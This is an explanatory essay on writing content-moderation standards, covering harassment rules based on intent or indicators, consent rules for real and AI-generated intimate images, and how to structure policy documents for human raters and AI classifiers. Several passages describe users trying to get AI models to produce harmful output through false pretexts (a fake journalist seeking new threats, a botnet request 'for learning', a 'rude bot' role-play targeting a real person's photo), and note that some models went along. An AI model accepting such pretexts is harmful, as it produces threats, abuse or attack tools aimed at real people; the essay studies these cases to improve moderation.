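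The experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgement the task needs. The community members answered on the assumption that the author was one of them, but the basic prompt didn't include this, so the models lacked a fact that the humans had. Some of the improvement may have come from supplying that fact, which the audit didn't test separately from the definitions. All the models are also well behind the best current ones, and the moderation systems were built for other tasks.

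Not knowing who belongs to a community is still a serious problem for a platform. It usually can't verify membership, and a racist can claim it as easily as anyone else.

### What courts have to find

Criminal courts face the same difficulty with more time and much better evidence. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted at a UN meeting in Morocco in 2012, proposes a test for when incitement to national, racial or religious hatred should be a crime. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) lists six factors:

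- **Context:** the social and political situation at the time.
- **Speaker:** the person's position and standing with the audience.
- **Intent:** negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- **Content and form:** how provocative and direct the speech was, and its style and arguments.
- **Extent:** how public and frequent it was, how many people it reached and whether they could act on it.
- **Likelihood:** a reasonable probability that it would lead to action against the group, even if nobody acted.

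According to a one-page guide from ICLRS (2022), a centre for the study of law and religion, speech must fulfil all six parts to be a crime. But it isn't obvious how speech would fulfil the "speaker" part, since everyone has some standing, and the plan sets no minimum audience size. The list works better as a guide to evidence than as a way to decide cases. Five of the six parts concern something other than the speaker's state of mind, and raters could record several of them.

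The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) dealt with threats against one person. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages were mundane, such as "Good morning sweetheart", while others suggested he was watching her or told her to die.

Under this ruling, a court can convict only if the statement conveyed a threat of violence to the person receiving it and the author was at least reckless. The first condition doesn't depend on the author's state of mind. Recklessness means that the author consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his words as threatening violence, even if he didn't want to frighten anyone. Colorado had proved only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, so the Court set aside the decision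 upholding the defendant's conviction.

The Court worried that, without the second requirement, people would hold back harmless remarks for fear of being misread. It decided against requiring proof of purpose because that would make real threats harder to prosecute while adding little protection for speech.

A person who knows the risk and doesn't care can be guilty under *Counterman* but not under the Rabat test, so a drafter who writes "intended" should say whether it covers that person. Recklessness may also be easier for raters to judge, because it can leave evidence. Counterman's new accounts strongly suggest that he knew his messages were unwelcome, though they don't prove that he knew they sounded violent.

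A content standard doesn't have to copy either threshold. Removing a post is much less serious than sending someone to prison, and the Rabat Plan separates criminal speech from speech that only justifies a civil suit or raises concern. But a platform makes far more decisions than a court, so even a low error rate affects many people.

### Four versions of the harassment rule

A drafter can replace intent with indicators, ask how a reasonable reader would take the message, judge only the content, or label intent and content separately. A fourth invented case helps compare them. A user tells an AI assistant that he is a journalist writing about intimidation and asks for ten new messages like the one the councillor received. In fact, he sent the original and plans to send these too.

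| | Work review | News report | "Make this hit harder" | False journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Allowed | Allowed, if the rule exempts quotations | Allowed, unless the user says he wants to frighten the partner | Missed |
| Reasonable reader | Raters split | Allowed, if raters picture a newspaper reader | Depends on how threatening the message is | Violation, if raters picture the councillor |
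| Content only | Raters may split | Violation | Depends on the wording of the message | Violation |
| Separate labels | Probably neither | Neither | Intent, if the message contains a threat | Content, and intent if raters doubt his story |

The first version might prohibit a message to or about a named person if the sender also contacts that person again after a request to stop, tells others to contact or confront them, or states a wish to frighten or hurt them. Raters can check each of these indicators, much as Dutch coders look for a visibly hurt victim.

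The rule allows the work review because it is a single message that states no hostile purpose. It also allows cruel reviews that a manager writes to drive someone out, as long as nobody tells him to stop and he never gives his reason. It misses the original message to the councillor too, because the sender wrote only once, stated no purpose and involved nobody else. The drafter could add "mentions where the person's family can be found", but that would also catch a neighbour who writes, "I know which school your children go to, so I can pick them up on Friday."

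People can also learn to avoid indicators. If raters counted messages per account, each of Counterman's new accounts would look like a first contact.

The second version bans messages that a reasonable person in the recipient's position would take as a threat or an attempt to humiliate. This catches the message about the children's school but not the neighbour. It also catches people who meant no harm but worded their message badly, which was the Court's concern in *Counterman*.

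"Reasonable" is open to interpretation, though, so the rule has to say who the reader is. The letter frightens the councillor who opens it but doesn't threaten someone who reads about it in the newspaper. A reader from the community may see affection in a reclaimed slur where an outsider sees abuse. Choosing raters who resemble the writers might help a little, but the gain was only 0.04 in the emotion study by Li and colleagues.

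**Content only.** The third version bans any text that threatens or degrades an identifiable real person, whatever its purpose. Raters no longer have to guess at motives, and the person posing as a journalist gains nothing by lying. CoPE's developers exclude rules that require inferring intent from the policies their classifier reads. This approach works best where the harm doesn't depend on the purpose, such as publishing a private person's home address.

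For harassment, a rule based on wording alone wrongly catches the news report and the councillor's own request for advice. It also misses "Good morning sweetheart" from a stranger the recipient has blocked several times, because the words are harmless on their own.

### Separate labels for intent and content

Berlin and Swanda give each conversation with an AI model two yes-or-no labels. "Intent" records whether the user is trying to cause or obtain harm. "Content" records whether harmful material appears in the conversation. Raters judge the whole conversation, because a user can build up to a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages.

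| Intent | Content | Example | Meaning for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses | Someone tried, and the model held |
| No | Yes | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person | Harmful material arrived through an innocent request |
| Yes | Yes | The model writes the defamatory message | A safeguard failed |
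| No | No | A user asks what counts as harassment | Nothing to act on |

A single label would not distinguish the first two rows. With two labels, the operator of a consumer chatbot can block only harmful content, since asking for it may not break the operator's rules. A company can also log harmful requests that its model refused, in case an employee keeps making them.

Raters still have to do some interpretation. Under Berlin and Swanda's harassment document, a rater can choose "violates" only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The document distinguishes hostile intent from criticism and debate, so the work review probably gets "no" on both labels.

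The content label is "no" for threats quoted in reporting or moderation, which covers the newspaper. A drafter would be wise to add threats shared by victims who ask for advice, so that the councillor can show an AI assistant the message she received. The intent label is "yes" when a user supplies a threat and asks the model to refine it, so "Make this hit harder" is a violation if the angry message contains a threat. If the message is only angry, it probably doesn't meet the third required element.

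The content label doesn't show who wrote the harmful text. If a user pastes in a threat and the model refuses to improve it, both labels may be "yes" even though the model did nothing wrong. Berlin and Swanda count this combination as a failure only when the system supplied the material, so raters would also need to record the source.

Judging intent separately does not necessarily make labels less consistent. Two leading AI models using the full harassment document disagreed on intent in 1.0 of every 1,000 real conversations and on content in 1.5. These rates are low partly because fewer than 1% of the conversations involved harassment.

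### Users who give a false purpose

Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people their purpose when they post certain kinds of content. They think the answers could be reliable evidence of intent. That seems optimistic for people trying to avoid a ban, but the question would give honest users an easy way to explain themselves and might lead some people to reconsider before posting.

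A stated purpose is much better evidence when it counts against the user. Few users falsely say they want to frighten someone, unless they are joking, but many have a reason to claim they are journalists, teachers or novelists. So a standard can accept a stated hostile purpose as an indicator and treat a harmless one as something to check against the rest of the request.

A conversation that Berlin and Swanda examined shows how difficult the check can be. A user asked how to build a botnet, a network of computers under one person's remote control, on his own equipment "for learning". He also wanted it to be as hard to detect as possible. Their document accepts a plausible lawful purpose. One of six AI models treated his stated purpose as credible, and Berlin and Swanda classed the case as ambiguous. The check is difficult partly because models differ in how much they trust users by default.

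An exclusion, the stated exception to a rule, is easier to apply when it depends on what the user asks for. The false journalist can qualify for an exclusion for "journalistic purposes" by claiming it in one sentence. An exclusion for "quoting or discussing a message that someone has already sent" would protect the newspaper and the councillor but not him, because he wants ten new threats. It would also stop a real journalist from getting invented examples, but that journalist could quote the original instead. Role-play calls for similar treatment. When a user sent a real person's photo to a "rude bot" and asked for an abusive description, one model treated the request as just role-play. Berlin and Swanda's document tells raters to disregard the role-play when the target is real.

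## Writing rules that depend on consent

To apply a rule against "non-consensual" sexual content, raters have to judge whether there was an agreement that people usually make outside the content itself. Someone can consent in a private message, in a contract or in person, and a photograph later posted on a platform won't show it. This section covers only adults, because raters don't consider consent when someone is or may be under 18.

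### Whose consent

"Non-consensual" can mean that a character in a story refuses sex, that a performer never agreed to what a film shows, or that someone made or shared an intimate image of a real person without their agreement. The evidence is different in each case. For example, a rater might have to judge a chapter of a novel in which a soldier rapes a prisoner, a pornographic film in which an actress struggles against ropes, or a photo of a woman in her underwear that an anonymous account posted without a caption.

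The story contains all the evidence about whether the prisoner consented, just as it does about a fictional attacker's intent. For the film, the evidence is in contracts, release forms and what the performers say afterwards, because an actress who agreed to every scene can act terrified and one whose producer threatened her can smile. The photo provides even less evidence. The woman is looking into the camera, so she probably knew about the picture, but she may have meant it for one person.

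The meanings can also conflict within a single image. If a user asks an AI tool for a picture of a named actress happily undressing, the woman in the picture looks willing, but the actress hasn't agreed to it. If a standard says only "non-consensual", one rater may ban the novel and another may allow the fake image.

### Imposed sex in fiction

Kijkwijzer, the Dutch questionnaire system, handles consent in stories with two questions: whether anyone imposes sex on another character, and whether the perpetrator suffers consequences. Coders can answer both from the film itself.

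The BBFC leaves more to its officers' judgment. Its guide to sexual violence rules out rape at U and PG, the two lowest ratings. At 12A, a film may only imply rape, and any sexual threat must be brief and presented negatively. At 15, a rape scene must not be detailed or prolonged. Even at 18, the BBFC may intervene if a realistic portrayal encourages imitation or weakens viewers' empathy.

*The Last Duel*, a 2021 film set in medieval France, is a useful test because it shows the same event from several points of view. In the squire Jacques LeGris's version, he and Marguerite consummate a flirtation. In hers, he overpowers her, dismisses her refusal and rapes her. BBFC officers could classify the film without deciding which version was true. The BBFC's 2019 research had identified factors that intensify sexual violence and usually point to an 18, including inviting the audience to empathise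 with the perpetrator, dwelling on his pleasure or on how he overpowers the victim, and prolonged threat beforehand. All of these appear across the two versions, and the film got an 18. The medieval setting made no difference because the research found that a historical context doesn't make such scenes less distressing.

A Kijkwijzer coder could also answer the first question without choosing a version, since one of them plainly shows imposed sex. The answer to the second is probably "yes" as well, because LeGris dies in the duel. But a drafter should be careful about letting a key lower the rating when a perpetrator is punished, because a young viewer would still have seen the same assault.

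*Tár* (2022) shows why "imposed" needs a definition. Its main character, a famous conductor, uses her status to groom and seduce younger women, mostly off-screen. The BBFC rated the film 15 for "sexually abusive behaviour", partly because viewers start out liking her and younger ones might not see that the film condemns what she does. Two Dutch coders could easily disagree about whether she imposes sex on anyone unless they know whether the word covers pressure from someone who controls the other person's career, or only force and threats.

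For pornography, the BBFC's policy covers both real and apparent lack of consent. Including apparent lack of consent means officers don't have to investigate what the performers agreed to. A scene that looks forced fails even if everyone involved consented. A scene that looks consensual also fails if outside evidence shows that it wasn't. The drawback is that the BBFC won't classify pornography in which consenting adults act out a convincing rape fantasy.

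Animation has no performers on screen, so a rule has to rest on what the characters do and how the film presents it. The BBFC evidently sees this as a separate subject, since its *Research* page lists a 2025 study of how the public perceives sexualised content in anime alongside a 2012 report on sexual and sadistic violence.

### Two AI images of public figures

The most detailed public record of a consent rule for real people's images concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but the board, which is a separate body, can only recommend policy changes.

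The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) covers two posts. One was a nude image resembling an Indian public figure, posted by an Instagram account that shared AI images of Indian women. The other, posted in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a man's hand groping a nude woman and named an American public figure in the caption. Meta had removed the American image but left the Indian one up until the Board took the case. The Board decided that neither post should stay up.

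Both posts broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which was part of Meta's harassment policy. When asked, Meta said the phrase covered images sexualised in ways the target was unlikely to want. So the rule depended on consent, although its wording and location suggested it was about hostility. The user who posted the American image said they had only meant to entertain people. That has no bearing on whether the woman agreed, though it sounds like a defence to harassment. An Indian charity that helps victims get such images removed told the Board it had never heard of the rule and had been reporting the images under other policies.

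The Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and moving the rule to the policy on sexual exploitation, which already covered real intimate photos. That policy required some sign that the person hadn't consented. The Board wanted Meta to accept evidence that an image was AI-generated or manipulated as one such sign.

In October 2025, Meta extended the policy to AI-generated imagery. It did not make AI generation a sign of missing consent, so raters still need other evidence that the person objects. In June 2026, the policy still contained the word "derogatory", and Meta didn't expect to change it.

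### Meta's indicators of non-consent

Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, an intimate image counts as non-consensual only if it meets three conditions. It must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose. And at least one of these indicators must be present:

- a vengeful context, such as a caption, comment or page title
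- an independent source, such as police records, media reports of a leak or a survivor's representative
- a report from the person in the image, or from someone with the same name.

Raters can check each indicator, but each one misses some cases. A man who posts his ex-girlfriend's photo without comment provides no vengeful context. Journalists seldom write about leaked pictures of people who aren't famous. In the 2024 cases, press coverage led Meta to add the American image to its bank of known violations, which its systems use to find and remove copies automatically. Meta added the Indian image only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

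Changing one word has also made the rule narrower. In 2024, the first condition read "non-commercial or produced in a private setting", but the "or" is now "and". A photo someone took of a partner on a nudist beach, for example, met the old condition but does not meet the new one. Requiring a private setting is odd for AI images, because the setting they show may never have existed.

Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy removes sexual imagery by default, partly to prevent non-consensual sharing, so Meta usually doesn't need to decide whether an explicit image was shared with consent. The indicators matter most for images that the nudity policy would leave up, such as pictures of people in lingerie.

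*Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a case that reached the Oversight Board in 2026, concerned an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user said it was an AI-generated imitation of a friend, who hadn't agreed to it and had already closed her account. Meta found no violation and restricted the clip to adults. It told the Board that it had no indication the woman was real. If she had reported the clip herself, Meta would have removed it.

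The same eight-second clip could therefore get either label, depending on who filled in the form. A report from the person shown is good evidence, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But Meta also treated the lack of a report as a reason to doubt that she existed, and the Board rightly objected. A woman who has closed her account is unlikely to see the clip, let alone report it.

The case also showed that Meta defines "near nudity" in two ways. The term includes lingerie under the sexual exploitation policy but not under the rule on sexualised photoshop. Meta has reason to do this, because applying the broader definition everywhere would remove many harmless pictures. But raters who switch between policies have to remember which definition applies. A drafter could avoid this problem by using "intimate clothing" for one of the meanings.

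The Board overturned Meta's decision and concluded that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It asked Meta to add AI-generated sexualised impersonation of real people to the indicators. Meta said in its September 2026 reply, also titled *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, that the change was not "operationally feasible" under the policy and might lead it to remove images that people share willingly, including AI pictures of themselves. Meta is formally still assessing the idea.

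### What two laws mean by consent

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them on request. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans "nudification" apps and similar AI systems. The laws regulate different acts, so what a person must have consented to differs between them.

| | Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
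| What it regulates | Publishing intimate images, or threatening to | Selling, supplying or using AI systems that make them |
| Real photographs | Covered | Covered only if an AI system alters them |
| Nature of consent | Affirmative, conscious and voluntary, without force, deception or pressure | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit |
| What the person must agree to | Publication | Generation or manipulation |
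| How realistic a fake must be | A reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real image | "Realistic" |
| In force | Crimes since May 2025, removal duty since 19 May 2026 | Since 2 December 2026 |

Of the two American offences, the definition of consent matters only for the one covering AI fakes, where prosecutors must show that the person didn't consent to publication. The offence for real photographs doesn't mention consent. Prosecutors must instead show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when the image was made or obtained. Both offences also require that the person didn't voluntarily expose what is shown in a public or commercial setting, that it isn't a matter of public concern, and that publication causes harm or is meant to. Apart from harm that only the victim can describe, a court can often establish these facts without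 knowing what happened between two people in private.

The Act also specifies that neither agreeing to the creation of an image nor sending it to somebody establishes consent to its publication. Any content standard should include the same rule, because raters who see a woman posing happily are likely to think that she consented, without considering what she consented to.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, an earlier draft from the European Parliament said only "without that person's consent". The final wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), adds the five adjectives and ties the consent to "that generation or manipulation". A model who agreed to a lingerie shoot has therefore not agreed to an AI tool undressing her in the pictures. If she agreed to that only for her own use, the EU ban wouldn't stop someone from posting the result, but the American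 offence could.

None of the adjectives helps a rater find out whether she agreed. In practice, the EU rule shifts much of the burden to the companies that make the tools. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, they can't put such systems on the market without adequate technical safeguards against this material. The meaning of "adequate" is still unsettled. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

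The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) proposed that AI tools be required to ask for consent before depicting a real person. The value of this rule would depend largely on whom the tool asks. A user who wants to make a nude image of a colleague will tick a box saying she agreed even if she didn't. Her own answer would be much better evidence, but the tool would need a way to contact her and check her identity.

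The American removal duty deals with missing evidence more directly. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. So a platform may assume consent until it receives a valid request.

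The Act's penalties and its liability protection both encourage removal. According to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), a platform that breaks the rules may have to pay $53,088 per violation. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith because its publication appears unlawful, even if the publication turns out to be lawful. Platforms will therefore probably remove some consensual images rather than examine each request closely.

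### Turning a ban into a rule

"No non-consensual intimate images" doesn't say what raters should assume when they know nothing about consent, which is most of the time. Here is one possible version for a platform that allows some adult imagery:

1. The rule covers images of an identifiable real adult who is nude, in underwear or engaged in sexual activity.
2. If the image is an ordinary photograph, leave it up unless an indicator is present.
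3. If AI has created or sexualised the image, remove it once there is evidence that it depicts a real person, unless that person posted or approved it.
4. The indicators are a caption or comment that threatens, mocks or says the person doesn't know; an offer to trade private pictures; a police, court or press report; a match with an image the platform has already removed under this rule; and an objection from the person shown.
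5. The person, or someone they authorise, can object through a form that asks for a link, a short statement and contact details. The platform hides the image while it checks the request, and removes it within 48 hours if the request is valid.
6. If anyone else reports an image, a reviewer looks for indicators and for evidence that the person is real, but the report alone doesn't prove a lack of consent.

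When no indicator is present, raters should record "no evidence of non-consent" rather than "consensual", because nobody has checked whether the person consented. If the person objects later, the label will still accurately describe what the rater knew at the time.

The drafter also needs exclusions for people who discuss abuse. In another case, the Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly removed two posts that raised awareness of sexual harassment, even though several human reviewers had assessed them and both captions made the purpose clear. Meta's exception for awareness-raising referred to "non-consensual touching", and the Board urged the company to extend it to other forms of harassment.

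Five invented posts show how the draft compares with simpler defaults. Under "presumed consent", raters assume the person agreed unless they find one of the indicators in point 4, even for AI images. Under "presumed non-consent", whoever posts an intimate image must show that the person in it agreed.

| Post | Presumed consent | Presumed non-consent | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman posts a photo of herself in underwear | Stays up | Removed unless she proves it is her | Stays up |
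| A man posts his ex-girlfriend's photo: "She thought this was just for me" | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| He posts the same photo without a caption | Stays up until she objects | Removed unless he fakes her consent | Stays up until she objects |
| A user posts an AI image of a named colleague in lingerie | Stays up until she objects | Removed | Removed |
| A user posts an AI image of an invented woman in lingerie | Stays up | Removed unless he proves she is invented | Stays up |

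The draft still doesn't protect the ex-girlfriend when there is no caption. Any rule that removed her photo would also remove the first woman's, because a rater can't tell the two posts apart.

### What each default gets wrong

In 2024, the Oversight Board considered asking Meta to presume that all imagery of these kinds was non-consensual. It decided against this because Meta would remove too much legitimate content and Meta's automated tools couldn't apply the presumption. Some experts the Board consulted in March 2026 still favoured a presumption of non-consent.

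Whether a presumption makes sense depends on what share of the images are abusive. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 ordinary intimate photographs, 5% of which were posted without consent, and 10,000 AI images of real people, 95% of which were posted without consent. Indicators are present for 40% of the abusive images and none of the others. When the platform demands proof of consent, 60% of honest users provide it and 10% of abusive users fake it.

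| | Ordinary photographs | AI images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed consent: abusive images left up | 300 | 5,700 |
| Presumed consent: consensual images removed | 0 | 0 |
| Presumed non-consent: abusive images left up | 50 | 950 |
| Presumed non-consent: consensual images removed | 3,800 | 200 |

For photographs, presuming non-consent would remove 250 more abusive images but also 3,800 consensual ones, about 15 for every additional abusive image. Someone who thinks that one abusive image does more harm than 15 wrongful removals could still defend that presumption. For AI images of real people, it would remove 4,750 more abusive images and only 200 consensual ones. The draft rule therefore treats the two differently.

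The 95% figure is the weak point. Meta is right that some people share AI pictures of themselves, but neither Meta nor the Board gives figures on how many do. A platform could get a rough estimate by contacting the people shown in a few hundred such images, where it can identify them. If half had consented, the case for the presumption would be much weaker.

A presumption about AI images also requires raters to decide whether the person shown is real. That is easy if the caption names a film star, but only people who knew the woman in the Instagram clip could have said whether she was real. The Board's broader 2024 recommendation treated AI generation itself as a sign of missing consent. This would have avoided the question, but raters could then have removed pictures of people who don't exist.

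The obvious remedy is to accept reports from friends, but Meta has a serious objection. It says it can't verify at scale that someone really speaks for the person shown, so strangers could make false claims against pictures that adults had posted willingly. The Board proposes letting users name trusted friends or relatives in advance, who could then report on their behalf. This would make verification much easier, but it wouldn't have helped a woman who had already closed her account unless the arrangement outlasted the account. Some Board members would also let any account holder report an image of someone they recognise who has no account. Under the draft rule, the friend's report would at least have made a reviewer check whether the woman was real.

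## Structuring the document that raters and models read

The draft rule on intimate images describes what raters should look for. Raters also need to know how much of a conversation to read, which test to apply first, and what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The ten parts that Berlin and Swanda use for every category make a useful checklist.

| Part | What it settles | In the harassment document |
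|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Which version this is and where it belongs | A category code and version number |
| Definition | What the category covers | Abuse aimed at a real person or identifiable group |
| Key terms | The required elements, with inclusions and exclusions | Real target, hostile personal intent, targeting behaviour |
| Scope | How much to read | The whole conversation |
| Behaviours | Typical forms | Threats, stalking, publishing private details |
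| Conservatism | What to do when unsure | Flag only clear cases |
| Intent and content | Which labels to give | One for the user's aim, one for the material |
| Boundaries | Where neighbouring categories begin | Abuse of an individual or of a group |
| Examples | How to apply the tests | Conversations with labels and reasoning |
| Edge cases | How past hard cases came out | A ruling for every disagreement the team investigated |

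Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts matter most, so the case for each one rests on other evidence.

### Definition, required elements and exclusions

A definition that repeats the category's name is of little use. For example, OpenAI's published definition of harassment covers "harassing language towards any target". Berlin and Swanda's version at least requires a real target, which excludes insults aimed at a chatbot or a fictional character.

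Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rules, and Chakrabarti advise defining each important term once and then using exactly that term throughout (*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, 2024). They warn that if a hate speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or add hobbyists.

Required elements help only if raters check for them. Two of Berlin and Swanda's four human raters labelled a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although the request lacked a required element, an identifiable target.

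Willner and Chakrabarti put exclusions before inclusions because most content doesn't belong in any given category. This order may help small models most. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the much larger Opus 4.6, it was stricter in 93% of cases, often because it matched a harmful keyword and failed to apply the exclusion that came after it. Nobody has tested whether putting the exclusions first would prevent these errors.

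### Scope, order and neighbouring categories

The unit of judgement has to match the harm. For example, a rater who sees one message at a time can't apply a test for sustained abuse.

The order of decisions matters because rules affect one another. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and sorted the links between them into four types. One rule can override another (as an exception for news does), be a condition for it, change how severe the outcome is, or have no effect on it. When ten AI models were asked to identify these links from the policy text, the best model's F1 score, averaged over the types, was only 0.65. A drafter should therefore state which rule takes precedence, since readers may not infer it.

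Raters also make mistakes when categories overlap. Another request in Berlin and Swanda's test was for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. It met all three elements of harassment, but two of the four raters said it wasn't harassment, probably because they had classified it as hate speech. Willner and Chakrabarti would prevent this by making categories mutually exclusive and listing the most important first, so that each item gets one label. Berlin and Swanda ask a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so the note would count as both harassment and hate speech. Either system can work, but the document has to specify which one raters are using.

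### Worked examples, past rulings and doubtful cases

A worked example should show the steps as well as the label, and it has to agree with the definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the category definitions they gave to AI models, so that "rally" might carry the definition of "march". Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the swapped definitions when labelling 11% of news reports of protests and kept to the original meanings for 56%. It followed the swapped definitions much more often once the researchers added examples labelled to match.

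Few teams would change a definition that drastically, and the models are several generations old. But a team that narrows its definition of "harassment" and keeps the old examples gives its models conflicting instructions. People probably learn from examples in the same way.

Past rulings are the part of the document that grows over time. Each ruling describes a case that raters disagreed on and gives a rule for deciding similar cases. For instance, Berlin and Swanda now classify threats made as part of a fraud under their standard on non-violent crime.

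For doubtful cases, the instruction in their harassment document is to flag only when every element is "unambiguously present". Two models can read it and still decide the same case differently, because it doesn't specify how suspicious of the user to be initially. A more specific instruction would let raters choose "cannot decide" if a particular missing fact could change the answer. *RuleSafe-VL* tested whether models recognise such cases. The best again scored 0.65, and giving models the separate rules didn't reliably help. So it seems wise to list the missing facts that justify "cannot decide", or raters and models will use it for anything difficult.

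### The harassment rule, rewritten

Here is "No harassment of a real person" in this form, in about 160 words:

> **Harassment, version 1**
>
> Read the whole conversation or article. Answer in order.
>
> 1. **Target.** Does it identify a real person, by name or otherwise? If not, choose "no violation".
> 2. **Quotation.** Does it only report, quote or seek advice about a message someone has already sent? If so, choose "no violation".
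> 3. **Conduct.** Does it threaten the person, openly or by implication, urge others to confront them, or continue contact after they asked for it to stop? Does it ask for help with any of these? If either answer is yes, choose "violates".
>
> Harsh criticism of someone's work is not a violation on its own.
>
> Abuse based on race or religion may also violate the hate speech standard. Label each standard separately.
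>
> **Examples.** Choose "violates" if a stranger tells a councillor, "We know which school your children go to". Choose "no violation" if a neighbour writes the same thing while offering the children a lift.
>
> **If unsure,** choose "cannot decide" if an unseen message could change the answer, and say which message. Otherwise choose "no violation".

The newspaper report and the councillor's question to an AI assistant about the message both stop at step 2. The work review reaches step 3, but it is not a violation because the manager doesn't threaten anyone, involve others or ignore a request to stop.

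The request "Make this hit harder" also reaches step 3, because the user hasn't sent the message yet. If the message contains a threat, the label is "violates". If it is only angry, the rater still has to check whether the assistant's reply added a threat. But an angry former business partner is quite likely to write "I'll see you in court", and the rule leaves unclear whether that is a threat. Raters would probably disagree, so the first entry in the file of rulings could be "A warning of lawful action, such as a lawsuit, is not a threat."

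The order of the steps also creates a loophole. Suppose someone cuts out the newspaper report, underlines the quoted threat and posts it through the councillor's door. Step 2 allows this because he is only quoting. Putting step 3 first would prohibit it, but would also prohibit the newspaper report. A narrower fix would be to rule that an anonymous copy sent to the target counts as a new threat.

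### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

A team could use the three steps in two ways. Raters could answer each question while a program works out the label, as Kijkwijzer does for films, or they could read the rule and give the verdict themselves. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods produce different labels.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for forum comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which made an item a violation. A dog, for instance, broke the rule if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. One group of participants answered only questions about the features, and the researchers computed the verdicts from their answers. Another group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked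 the features that justified their answer. For each code, 20 people in each group labelled each of 2,000 images or comments. The study had 3,373 participants.

The factual answers produced more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers made an item a violation was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less likely to say the feature was present.

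Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It remained when a third group answered the factual questions after learning the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap also didn't depend on whether people gave their verdict before or after the reasons, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against verdicts from people who had seen the rule. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted. For forum comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

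Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when they reach a verdict. Someone could lose their pet if a verdict wrongly calls a medium-sized dog "large", while the same mistake in a description is harmless.

The formula can make this worse. Suppose raters wrongly tick each of three features on 10% of innocent items, and the mistakes are independent (the numbers are invented). If any one feature is enough, the program will flag 27% of innocent items. A person giving a verdict can dismiss a weak suspicion, but a program treats a doubtful "yes" like any other. When a standard requires all its elements, as Berlin and Swanda's does, mistakes can make the computed verdict too lenient instead. If raters recognise each of three elements in 90% of real violations, the program will catch only 73% of them.

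The study treats the human verdicts as correct, which is questionable. NICAM chose factual questions partly because film companies' coders have a reason to be lenient, and a team that relies on such coders may prefer the stricter result. The codes also left out anything that depended on intent, so the size of the gap for a harassment standard is unknown.

A reasonable compromise is to copy the second group's task, in which raters see the rule, give a verdict and then record the facts behind it. The team can still recalculate labels when the policy changes, and an item whose facts contradict its verdict is worth reviewing. A team that wants to compute verdicts anyway should first collect both kinds of label for a few hundred items and see how much they differ.

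### Instructions or past decisions

A policy can be conveyed through written rules or through past decisions that new ones should be consistent with. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers gave AI models either the platform's policy, which they divided into 177 rules, or ten past decisions for each label along with ten harmless posts. They created the reference labels themselves.

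On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored an F1 of 0.60 with the rules and 0.59 with the examples, which is effectively a tie because only 27 of the posts were violations. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22, with no false alarms but 88% of the violations missed. The comparison is a little unfair to Bluesky because the researchers applied their own reading of its policy, as Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' full instructions.

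Models that saw only the labels' names and short descriptions flagged far too many posts, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number. But when the models explained their decisions on another 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, they cited only part of the policy. Gemma 4 never cited 50% of the rules, Qwen 3.5 never cited 48%, and 40% were never cited by either model.

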